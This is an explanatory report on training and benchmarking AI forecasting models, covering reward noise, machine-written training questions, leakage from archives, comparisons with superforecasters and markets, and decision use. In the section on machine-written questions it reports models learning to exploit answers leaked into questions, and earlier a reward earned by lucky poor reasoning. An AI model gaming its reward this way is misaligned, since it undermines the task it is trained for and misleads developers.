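Training can still work without anyone confirming each improvement, because the small updates add up. The noise causes the most trouble when a developer has to choose between two versions of a model. In an example run in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, the average reward on validation questions rose from 0.800 to 0.826 over 64 steps, fell to 0.807 by step 96 and recovered to 0.829 by step 128. A developer who stopped at step 96 would have missed most of the gain.

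FutureSearch reduces the noise by giving every version the same questions and averaging the differences. On 1,810 shared questions, its best system led the strongest rival in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many questions.

Making more attempts at each question doesn't remove the luck, because all the attempts share one outcome. That luck can also reward poor work. In one session that Afifi and colleagues publish, their trained agent had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and listed his possible election among the uncertainties, although he had won nineteen months earlier. It gave a probability of 0.20, and the question resolved "no", for an excellent Brier score of 0.04. This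 session was part of an evaluation, but in training it would have earned a reward of 0.96.

Scoring the model against the market price instead of the outcome can give a steadier signal. If the price is 0.75, the model immediately gets that precise target instead of a 0 or a 1. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* started this way but later switched to real outcomes, because a model that learns to match prices also learns the market's mistakes and isn't rewarded for correcting them. It reports much larger improvements from a new environment that hides later information. However, that environment fetches old pages through the Wayback Machine, which, without an extra check, can return copies from after the simulated date.

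Luck is also shared between questions. One of the test questions used by Turtel and colleagues was whether London's highest temperature on 16 February would be between 37 and 38°F. Markets usually offer a set of these, one for each range, and a single thermometer reading settles them all. If questions come in groups of *m* whose score differences correlate at *ρ*, then *n* of them are worth about

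*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 questions are worth 267, and the developer needs 5,400 to do the work of 1,200.

A model can learn the wrong lesson when the same chance events decide many of its training questions. About a third of the questions that Afifi and colleagues used, or roughly 22 in each batch of 64, were about cryptocurrency and finance. If prices happen to rise throughout the training period, a model that always predicts a rise will earn good rewards until they crash.

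### What the trained models achieved

The table includes an experiment from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) in which the model had to name an answer as well as give a probability. The rows use different questions, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Reward | Result on later questions |
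|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | A 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 written by AI | Brier score | 0.215 before, 0.190 after (1,265 questions) |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 written by AI, about 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier score | Better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (302 questions) |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion weights | 1,028 Polymarket events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier score | 0.731 before, 0.626 after (230 events) |
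| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier score | 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (265 questions) |

Turtel and colleagues gave their model news headlines from before the forecast date. Training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions brought its score to 0.199. The researchers then made two changes at once, adding the 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question, which produced the rest of the improvement. The result beat OpenAI's o1, a leading model when the work began, which scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151 at the same times, so training closed well under half of the gap between the model and the market.

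A forecaster who answered 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, beating both the agent from Afifi and colleagues and every leading model they tested. The market scored 0.189. The paper describes the agent as ahead of all those models, but its lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 is far too small to mean anything on a test of 265 questions. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.15 on a question, confirming that lead would take around 18,000 independent questions.

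Training improved the agent's calibration. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its search attempts also fell, from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The researchers interpret this as discipline, but the agent may equally have learned that searching was seldom useful. The environment filtered present-day web pages for information from after the question's date, and in the Iran session the filter rejected both pages the agent tried to open, including an article from 2024. An archive of dated copies could have supplied an old version of each page, so this experiment is a decent argument for building something like Time Portal.

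The most convincing evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, whose agent searched a dated collection of news, read articles and ran calculations. Many of their questions had more than two options, so they added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over all the options. Lower scores are better, and spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. The model scored 0.731 before training, which is barely better than that, and 0.626 after training, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95% intervals before and after training don't overlap. The trained model still trailed the Polymarket crowd on the logarithmic score, by 0.40 per forecast, compared with 0.73 before training.

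To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the articles it found before and after training to models without search tools. The articles found after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06, and with no articles it was still better by 0.035. Training therefore improved the forecasts much more by making the model better at turning evidence into probabilities than by helping it find better evidence.

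A developer can also train a model without the archive by giving it prepared bundles of articles, as Chandak and colleagues did. When Ye and colleagues tested this method on GLM-4.5-Air, the resulting agent used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. Training on prepared articles gives a model no practice in searching for evidence. The agent's score on their main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on questions from FutureX. Afifi and colleagues also cite an experiment by the forecasting company Mantic, in which training on about 10,000 questions raised a model's score by 7 points when it had research notes to read and by 3 when it didn't.

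An archive looks more valuable for another use, which is asking about the same event at several dates. Ye and colleagues trained a model this way, and a version trained on one date per event, with the same amount of practice per step, reached only 0.668. The extra dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. Time Portal can place an agent at any minute, so its customers could get many training tasks from each event, though all of them would share one outcome.

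Perplexity trained GLM-5.3 Flash on Polymarket questions with its own dated snapshots and reports that the model's score rose from 0.77 to 0.80, just above the market's 0.79. If these scores are 1 minus the Brier score, as they appear to be, confirming the 0.01 lead would take about 700 independent questions, again assuming a typical difference of 0.15 between forecasts. None of the trained models in the table beat the market, so this result is worth repeating on new questions.

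### Writing questions by machine

People write too few forecasting questions for large-scale training, so developers have language models write them from news articles. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles from five outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek's V3 wrote up to three questions per article, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. A model from Meta then rejected questions that their source article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one from each article and removed hints to the answer. This left 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions.

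More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade such hints. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the hints removed.

Dates are harder to fix, because newspapers often report an event late. If an article from May describes an appointment made in March, the answer to a question set in April is already public. Chandak and colleagues checked for this in their test set, and 36% of the questions failed because the event had happened before the test period. They didn't run the same check on the training questions because of the cost.

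Questions with open answers also need a different reward. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident. When they used only the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.05, earned an average of 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown". Adding a full point for a correct answer raised that average to 0.0525 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so exaggerating confidence still didn't increase the expected reward.

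Training on generated questions can improve a model's forecasts on questions that people wrote. *Future-as-Label* reports that training the model Qwen3-32B on questions from past news improved its Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27%. The format of the training questions also matters. Chandak and colleagues found that training on a mixture of open-answer and yes-or-no questions improved forecasts in both formats. Training only on open-answer questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions improved open-answer forecasts very little.

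The whole training set cost $2,200 to write, or about 4 cents a question. At that rate, writing the 2.5 million questions that Epochal has the budget to use would cost about $105,000 and require roughly 12 million articles, a tiny part of its archive. The number of questions is therefore less of a limit than it seemed. It is harder to find questions that test different things and whose answers the model hasn't already memorized.

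### Which questions get asked

The questions a model learns from are not a random sample. Chandak and colleagues point out that all the main platforms have too many questions about American politics, and that each has its own speciality: cryptocurrency on Polymarket, technology on Metaculus, sport on Kalshi and users' private lives on Manifold. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90, which makes training more informative but gives the model no experience of long shots.

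Questions written from news articles are subtly biased toward action, because articles are usually written only when something happens. For example, "Which company will the government buy a stake in by September?" makes sense only if the government buys a stake. A model trained on thousands of these questions may learn to predict action too often, when the most common outcome in politics and business is that nothing changes by the deadline.

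Collecting only resolved questions can also distort the answers. Suppose 100 questions in January ask whether different events will happen by the end of the year, and 40 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the months. At the end of June, about 20 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", and the other 80 are still open. A model trained only on the resolved questions would learn that such events always happen. Turtel and colleagues kept this bias out of their test set by including only questions whose original deadline had passed. Old questions have an advantage here, because every deadline from 2009 passed long ago.

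### Do old lessons still apply?

Epochal's plan assumes that practice on events from 1999 or 2009 will help a model forecast events in 2027. None of these experiments tests that directly. The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on 20,000 yes-or-no Manifold questions spanning five years and found that it improved on Metaculus questions from mid-2025. That is encouraging, but most of the improvement may have come from the more recent training questions.

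Monthly scores on the main test declined gradually from May to August 2025 for both trained and untrained models, as one would expect when events are further in time from a model's training data. The trained versions scored higher than the untrained ones in all four months.

Some lessons probably last for decades, such as that official deadlines slip, that rumoured mergers often come to nothing, and that a forecaster who has read one article should be less confident than one who has read ten. If most of the improvement comes from learning how confident to be, as the article swap by Ye and colleagues suggests, much of it could carry over from old questions to new ones. Chandak and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on general tests of knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. Other lessons go out of date. A model trained on questions from the 2010s would have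 learned that interest rates stay near zero, and one trained on questions from 1999 would have learned which news sites to trust that year.

Developers can also train a model on questions about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,047 new questions a day, or nearly 750,000 a year, stores the agent's attempts and trains on them when the outcomes arrive. Neither the web nor the model's memory can contain the answers when the agent makes its attempts. But the system has to wait for each outcome. If the model updates daily and a question takes three months to resolve, the stored attempt comes from a version about ninety updates old by the time the system can train on it.

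Old decades are therefore most useful for long-range questions and rare events, but the archive contains fewer rare events than its size suggests. The United States has had three recessions since 1996. Even if a developer wrote 100,000 questions about them, covering bankruptcies, house prices and unemployment in every state, the model would still have practised on only three recessions.

Epochal could test how well lessons from older events apply to new ones by training three copies of one model on equal numbers of questions, the first from around 2000, the second from around 2010 and the third from the past year, then scoring all three on events that haven't happened yet. Many of the older outcomes would already be in the model's original training text, so if the copy trained on questions from 2000 did poorly, its lessons could be out of date or it could have learned to recall outcomes instead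 of forecasting them. Repeating the test with a model whose original training text stopped before 2000 would separate the two explanations, though that model would be much weaker to begin with.

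## How well AI systems forecast now

Some AI systems already predict events about as well as teams of expert human forecasters in live tests, where everyone answers before the event happens. Any forecaster that Epochal trains will have to compete with these systems.

### Level with the superforecasters of 2024

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 questions about future events, which a program generates and regularly updates. Its dataset questions ask how a published series of numbers will change, such as a share price. Its market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events. When the benchmark launched, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, a term made famous by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.)

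The gap then narrowed steadily. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. Over the previous year, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place, ahead of every model, to 22nd. By April 2026 the superforecasters' lead was 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would draw level in November.

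AI systems had likely matched superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. The test could easily miss a small real difference, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate.

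*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported parity eight months earlier, but its developers tested it on ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved and found later information in 1.65% of their search results, a problem the July result doesn't have.

By October the best agents had narrowly overtaken the superforecasters, scoring 68.9 points to their 68.5, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent. The points are from the benchmark's Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and answering 0.5 to every question earns 50. These scores correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.097 and 0.099.

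That lead is too small to mean much. In July, Lightning Rod (2026), a company that develops forecasting models, reported a score of 69.3 for the superforecasters. By October their score had fallen by 0.8 points, twice the agents' lead, even though the benchmark's last superforecaster predictions date from 2024. The drop probably comes from recalculating the scores as more questions resolved.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human result that hasn't been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound. The latest models and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty.

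Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where a reference forecaster scored 0.12, and a new model scores 0.10 on later questions where the reference scores 0.14. Both are better than the reference by 0.04, so the adjustment treats them as equal. But if the reference has become worse, perhaps because its knowledge is out of date, the adjustment overrates the new model. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

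### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter forecasting bots, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the Pros as hand-picked. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus then compares two teams, the ten Pros and the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team gave the actual outcome probability *b* and the Pros gave it *h*, the bots' score is

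100 × ln(*b*/*h*).

For example, a bot that forecasts 0.63 when the Pros forecast 0.70 scores about −10.5 if the event happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for all six seasons with Pros.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
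| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A year later the difference was under 1%. The later result has a *p*-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6.0, so either side could still have a modest real advantage.

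The parity is between the bots as a team and the Pros as a team. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot on the 99 shared questions, and in the summer four did. A customer who buys forecasts from one AI company may therefore get slightly worse forecasts than the combined result suggests.

### The contest Mantic won

雷峰网 reports that the forecasting company Mantic's AI beat every human entrant in an international contest in 2026, the first time an AI had done so. Eclibra identifies the contest as the summer Metaculus Cup. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also reports that an AI won the seasonal Cup for the first time.

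Many of Mantic's 676 opponents were probably amateurs, since Metaculus (2026) welcomes new as well as experienced forecasters to the Cup. Eclibra therefore exaggerates when it calls them superforecasters in its headline. But the field did include some of the best forecasters on the site, and Mantic had to finish ahead of them too.

Mantic's final margin is unclear, but it was still fifth on 20 August, near the end of the season. It had 533 points then, while another bot, laertes, led with 661 and the best human had 621, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

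A season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck strongly affects who wins. Mantic's bot came fourth among the bots in the spring FutureEval tournament, averaging 16.0 points on about 293 questions, with a margin of error of ±4.3. If scores in the Cup vary as much, the margin of error on fifty questions is about ±10, which is about twice the 5-point gap between the first and tenth bots in the spring tournament. Mantic's victory is good evidence that its system is among the best, but not that it is better than the people it beat.

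A bot's win in the summer Cup also surprised other forecasters. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, so their forecast received a Brier score of 0.72.

### Research, averaging and correction

Most successful systems use general-purpose models without specific training in forecasting. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic writes that the best approach so far combines such a model with a program that gathers evidence for each question. Epochal aims to improve on this by training models to forecast.

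Cassi's program breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval tournament, runs several kinds of research in parallel. According to its developer, it searches the news, gets reports from other AI search services, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. It then combines the forecasts from several runs.

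Suppose four runs on the same question give 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.85. Their average is 0.65. If the event happens, the four runs have an average Brier score of 0.139, while the averaged forecast scores 0.123. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.439 and 0.423. The averaged forecast is better by 0.016 either way, because the gain always equals the variance of the four forecasts. One run may still beat the average, but nobody knows in advance which one will.

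Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the runs share. If the runs are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.6, averaging four of them removes 30% of the error variance, and averaging a hundred removes only about 40%. Combining models that make different mistakes therefore helps. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source entrant in the spring, included Grok for this reason.

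Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. In the spring, bot teams of every size from two to ten did about equally well against the Pros, but larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

An average of forecasts can also be too moderate. Suppose the probability of an event starts at 0.5, and two agents find independent pieces of evidence, each of which alone would raise it to 0.8. Each piece multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the average of the two forecasts is only 0.8.

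Developers can correct this by checking how often past events happened at each stated probability, then fitting a formula such as

corrected forecast = *q*^*a* / (*q*^*a* + (1 − *q*)^*a*),

where *q* is the original forecast. An *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 0.5. With *a* at 1.5, for example, 0.70 becomes 0.78. If such events really happen 78% of the time, the correction improves the average Brier score by 0.0064, but if 0.70 was right all along, it worsens the score by the same amount.

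The correction is riskier for unlikely events, since it turns a 7% forecast into 2%. It also moves forecasts the wrong way if the agent is already overconfident, which de Neufville lists as a current flaw; *a* should then be below 1. A developer has to fit *a* on one set of resolved questions and test it on another.

### Extending a series or researching an event

Time-series models such as TimeGPT and TimesFM forecast by extending patterns in numbers. TimesFM divides a series into short stretches and predicts the next stretch from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It doesn't need information about what the numbers measure.

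One spring FutureEval question asked for the average price of regular petrol in the United States in April 2026. Metaculus reports that it was $4.103 a gallon. A time-series model could predict a range from past prices. A forecast with a mean of $3.90 and a standard deviation of 15 cents would imply about a 9% chance of a price above $4.10. An agent could start from that estimate and raise it after reading that a large refinery had closed.

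Another question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. OpenAI had no series of earlier filings to extend, so a forecaster had to look for reports about its bankers, its finances and its executives' plans. Agents can answer both kinds of question, and they can run a time-series model as one of their tools.

AI systems caught up with human forecasters sooner on questions that depend mostly on series of numbers. On ForecastBench, they matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, but none outranked them on market questions until July. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. There were only 21 numeric questions, so that difference could be luck.

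### Beating the market price

The price on a busy prediction market is harder to beat than a human expert, and AI systems haven't reliably beaten it. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with a program that copies that price. By 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price.

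None of the 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market price after an adjustment for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, about 26 of them would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% level even if all were exactly as good as it. A version of Cassi's system from May and the superforecaster median came closest.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price may still add information that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose the squared gap from the true probability averages 0.01 for the price and 0.02 for the forecaster. If their errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging the two forecasts reduces that figure to 0.0075, which is better than the price alone.

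By this more generous standard, current models still do poorly. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026. The leading models added almost no information to the price in a busy market, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. One round is weak evidence for a difference that large, but it suggests that forecasters with similar Brier scores can have different abilities.

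Thinly traded markets seem easier to beat. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his system had already made most of the easy profits and similar bots were now competing with it. Profits like these come from speed and constant attention as well as accuracy, since a bot can check hundreds of markets while a person studies one.

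### A test for superhuman forecasting

Epochal's goal of superhuman prediction needs a testable definition. A reasonable one is that a single AI system, named in advance, beats a team of the best human forecasters on the same unresolved questions by more than luck can explain. The system must be named in advance because the best of 274 bots may just be the luckiest. The human forecasters should be allowed to use ordinary AI tools, as de Neufville reports that top forecasters already do. On market questions, the system should also be more accurate than the market price.

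Given the variation in the spring FutureEval scores, detecting a two-point lead over the Pros would take about 330 independent questions, or more than three seasons at 99 shared questions a season. A two-point lead means giving the actual outcome about 2% more probability than the Pros did. Detecting a one-point lead would take about 1,300 questions.

No current system has passed such a test. The best bots are close to the Pros as a team but haven't been shown to beat them or busy markets. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. If they are right, Epochal could train an excellent forecaster and still fail this test on geopolitics. The rapid progress since mid-2025 doesn't show whether they are right, because it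 has only brought the bots up to the human level.

Even if an AI system clearly passed a forecasting test, the result would apply only to the kinds of question in that test. Eclibra notes that ForecastBench's longest questions extend only a year ahead. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system read 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave a 7% chance. The system from Preseen, a rival company, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may share the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

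AI systems are less clearly weak on subjects with little English-language coverage. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He also says agents can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test, even over short periods. If each event has a 1% chance of happening, it takes about 1,600 independent questions to show that a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 2%, and only about sixteen of those events would happen.

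## Using forecasts to make decisions

Epochal plans to build a leading AI model for decision support because it believes superhuman forecasting could change almost every industry, according to InternetUA, citing Bloomberg. So far it offers only Time Portal, a place for agents to practise. 雷峰网 reports that other AI laboratories can already connect to Time Portal, and argues that it was always intended as a training ground for the whole industry rather than a forecasting model. That aim is in tension with Epochal's plan to build its own model, because laboratories that train in Time Portal may produce competing models.

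The launch coverage names no customers and gives no prices. According to 林, Epochal is focusing first on agents' decisions and accurate backtesting. Trading firms would want both, but none has announced being a customer.

### When a forecast is worth paying for

Suppose a warehouse owner can pay 20 a season to protect the stock against floods, a flood costs 100 if the stock is unprotected, and floods come in 30% of seasons. Always buying protection costs 20 a season and never buying it costs an average of 30, so an owner without a forecast always buys it.

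Now suppose a forecaster sorts the seasons into two equal groups and correctly gives them flood chances of 0.05 and 0.55. The owner skips protection in the first group, losing an average of 5 a season, and pays 20 a season for protection in the second. The average cost falls from 20 to 12.5, so the forecasts are worth 7.5 a season. Perfect foresight would cut the cost to 6.

The owner should buy protection whenever the chance of a flood is above 20/100, or 0.2. If a forecaster's probabilities are always 0.25 or 0.35, the owner buys protection every time, just as before, so the forecasts are worth nothing. The table compares four well-calibrated forecasters and adds a second owner, who pays 50 for protection and so should buy it only when the chance is above 0.5.

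| Forecasts | Brier score | Saving if protection costs 20 | Saving if protection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.55, equally often | 0.148 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 or 0.50, equally often | 0.170 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.23 in nine seasons out of ten, 0.93 in the other | 0.166 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 or 0.35, equally often | 0.208 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster in the third row has a slightly better Brier score than the one in the second row. It is useless to the first owner but the best choice for the second owner. Customers therefore can't use a leaderboard to choose which forecaster to buy unless they also know which probabilities would change their decisions.

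Acting on bad forecasts can be worse than having no forecasts. If the true chance is 0.25 when the forecast is 0.05, and 0.35 when the forecast is 0.55, the first owner's average cost rises to 22.5, which is higher than if the owner ignored the forecaster.

When the stakes are high, Epochal's forecasts could save customers far more than they cost. If the flood would cost $100,000, the first forecaster saves $7,500 a season, and a forecast from a leading model costs about $1. But customers will pay only for an improvement on what they already have. If a market price that customers can see for free already separates seasons with a 0.05 chance of flooding from those with a 0.55 chance, even a perfect forecaster saves only another $6,500 a season. AI systems haven't reliably forecast more accurately than prices on busy markets, so Epochal's best prospects are probably questions that no market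 covers, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver late.

### Who uses AI forecasts now

Weather services are among the most advanced users of AI forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. According to Leiphone (雷峰网), time-series models are the more mature and widely used branch of AI forecasting, and are typically used to predict sales and electricity demand. Insurers have long bought computer simulations of storms and floods to help set premiums, but there is little public evidence that they rely on AI agents to research questions on the web.

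In July 2024, the hedge fund Bridgewater started a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. Bridgewater's AI laboratory developed AIA Forecaster. Trading firms rarely explain how much of their profit comes from forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how well trading on them works.

The property website Zillow had less success using price forecasts to buy houses for resale. It closed that business in November 2021 after paying more for many houses than it expected to get back. Such a business is risky partly because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the offers are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, but owners accept only offers above what their house is worth. The company then overpays by an average of about $16,000 for each house it buys. Zillow's published estimates also affect what houses sell for,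 according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022).

### Predicting what happens and choosing what to do

The warehouse owner's decision is easier than a doctor's in one respect, because buying protection doesn't affect the river, while the choice of treatment affects whether the patient recovers. The doctor needs to know the patient's chances with each treatment, but the records contain only the result of the treatment each patient received.

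*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a well-known 1997 model that predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to survive with the usual hospital care. The researchers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and they explicitly assumed that patients at low risk in hospital would do about as well at home. That assumption was wrong for patients with asthma, who survived more often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals were more likely to send them straight to intensive care.

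Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home. For other patients, the figures are 8% on an ordinary ward and 10% at home. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and gets a good Brier score for doing so. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send patients with asthma first, even though they are more likely than the others to die there.

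Past decisions also affect records in less obvious ways. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found sudden jumps in the death rate at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Without treatment, the risk should rise smoothly, so the jumps suggest that doctors changed the treatment when a patient's result passed one of these levels.

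An agent practising in Time Portal would face the same problem with companies. Firms that hire bankruptcy lawyers go bankrupt more often than other firms, so a good forecaster raises its estimate of the chance of bankruptcy when it reads that a firm has hired them. An executive who concluded that the firm should sack its lawyers would be making a serious mistake. The training reward depends only on what happened, so it doesn't distinguish a cause from a warning sign.

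Asking a conditional question helps only a little. A customer might ask whether unemployment will exceed 5% if the central bank raises interest rates. Developers can score the forecast when the bank raises them, but banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong, so the scored cases aren't a fair sample. Randomised trials solve this problem because they assign the options by chance. The archive presumably contains the published results of many trials. A capable agent could read them and reason about causes, but rewarding it for predicting events wouldn't specifically teach it to do so.

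It's also hard to notice the harm afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

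Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and everyone used to get radiotherapy. Six months later, 70% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group were alive. If the fast-growing group stops getting radiotherapy, its survival falls to 30%, and overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the chance that it gives a random survivor a higher probability of survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. This measure rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the hospital retrains the model on the new results, its Brier score also improves, from 0.23 to 0.21.

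van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for a simple choice between treating and not treating, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making that choice. If its probabilities are still right, the doctors' new decisions haven't changed anyone's chances. This doesn't apply to the flood, where protection reduces the damage without changing the chance of a flood.

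### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same formula applies to a lender with very risky customers. Suppose a borrower has a 0.70 chance of defaulting when the lender's forecast is 0.50, and each extra 0.10 in the forecast adds 0.02 to that chance because the lender charges more interest. A forecast of 0.70 then raises the true chance to 0.74. If the lender retrains the model on the new defaults, the model forecasts 0.74, which raises the chance to 0.748. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 0.75, where it equals the true chance.

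Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when it is the best fit to the conditions it has created. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. Otherwise, the model may keep changing with each retraining.

A bank run can have more than one stable point. Suppose a bank has a 0.05 chance of failing this month if nobody is alarmed, and a famous forecaster publishes a probability of failure. Depositors ignore any forecast up to 0.10. Above that, they start withdrawing money, and the chance of failure rises linearly with the forecast, reaching 0.98 at a forecast of 0.50 and staying there for higher forecasts.

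| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.020 |

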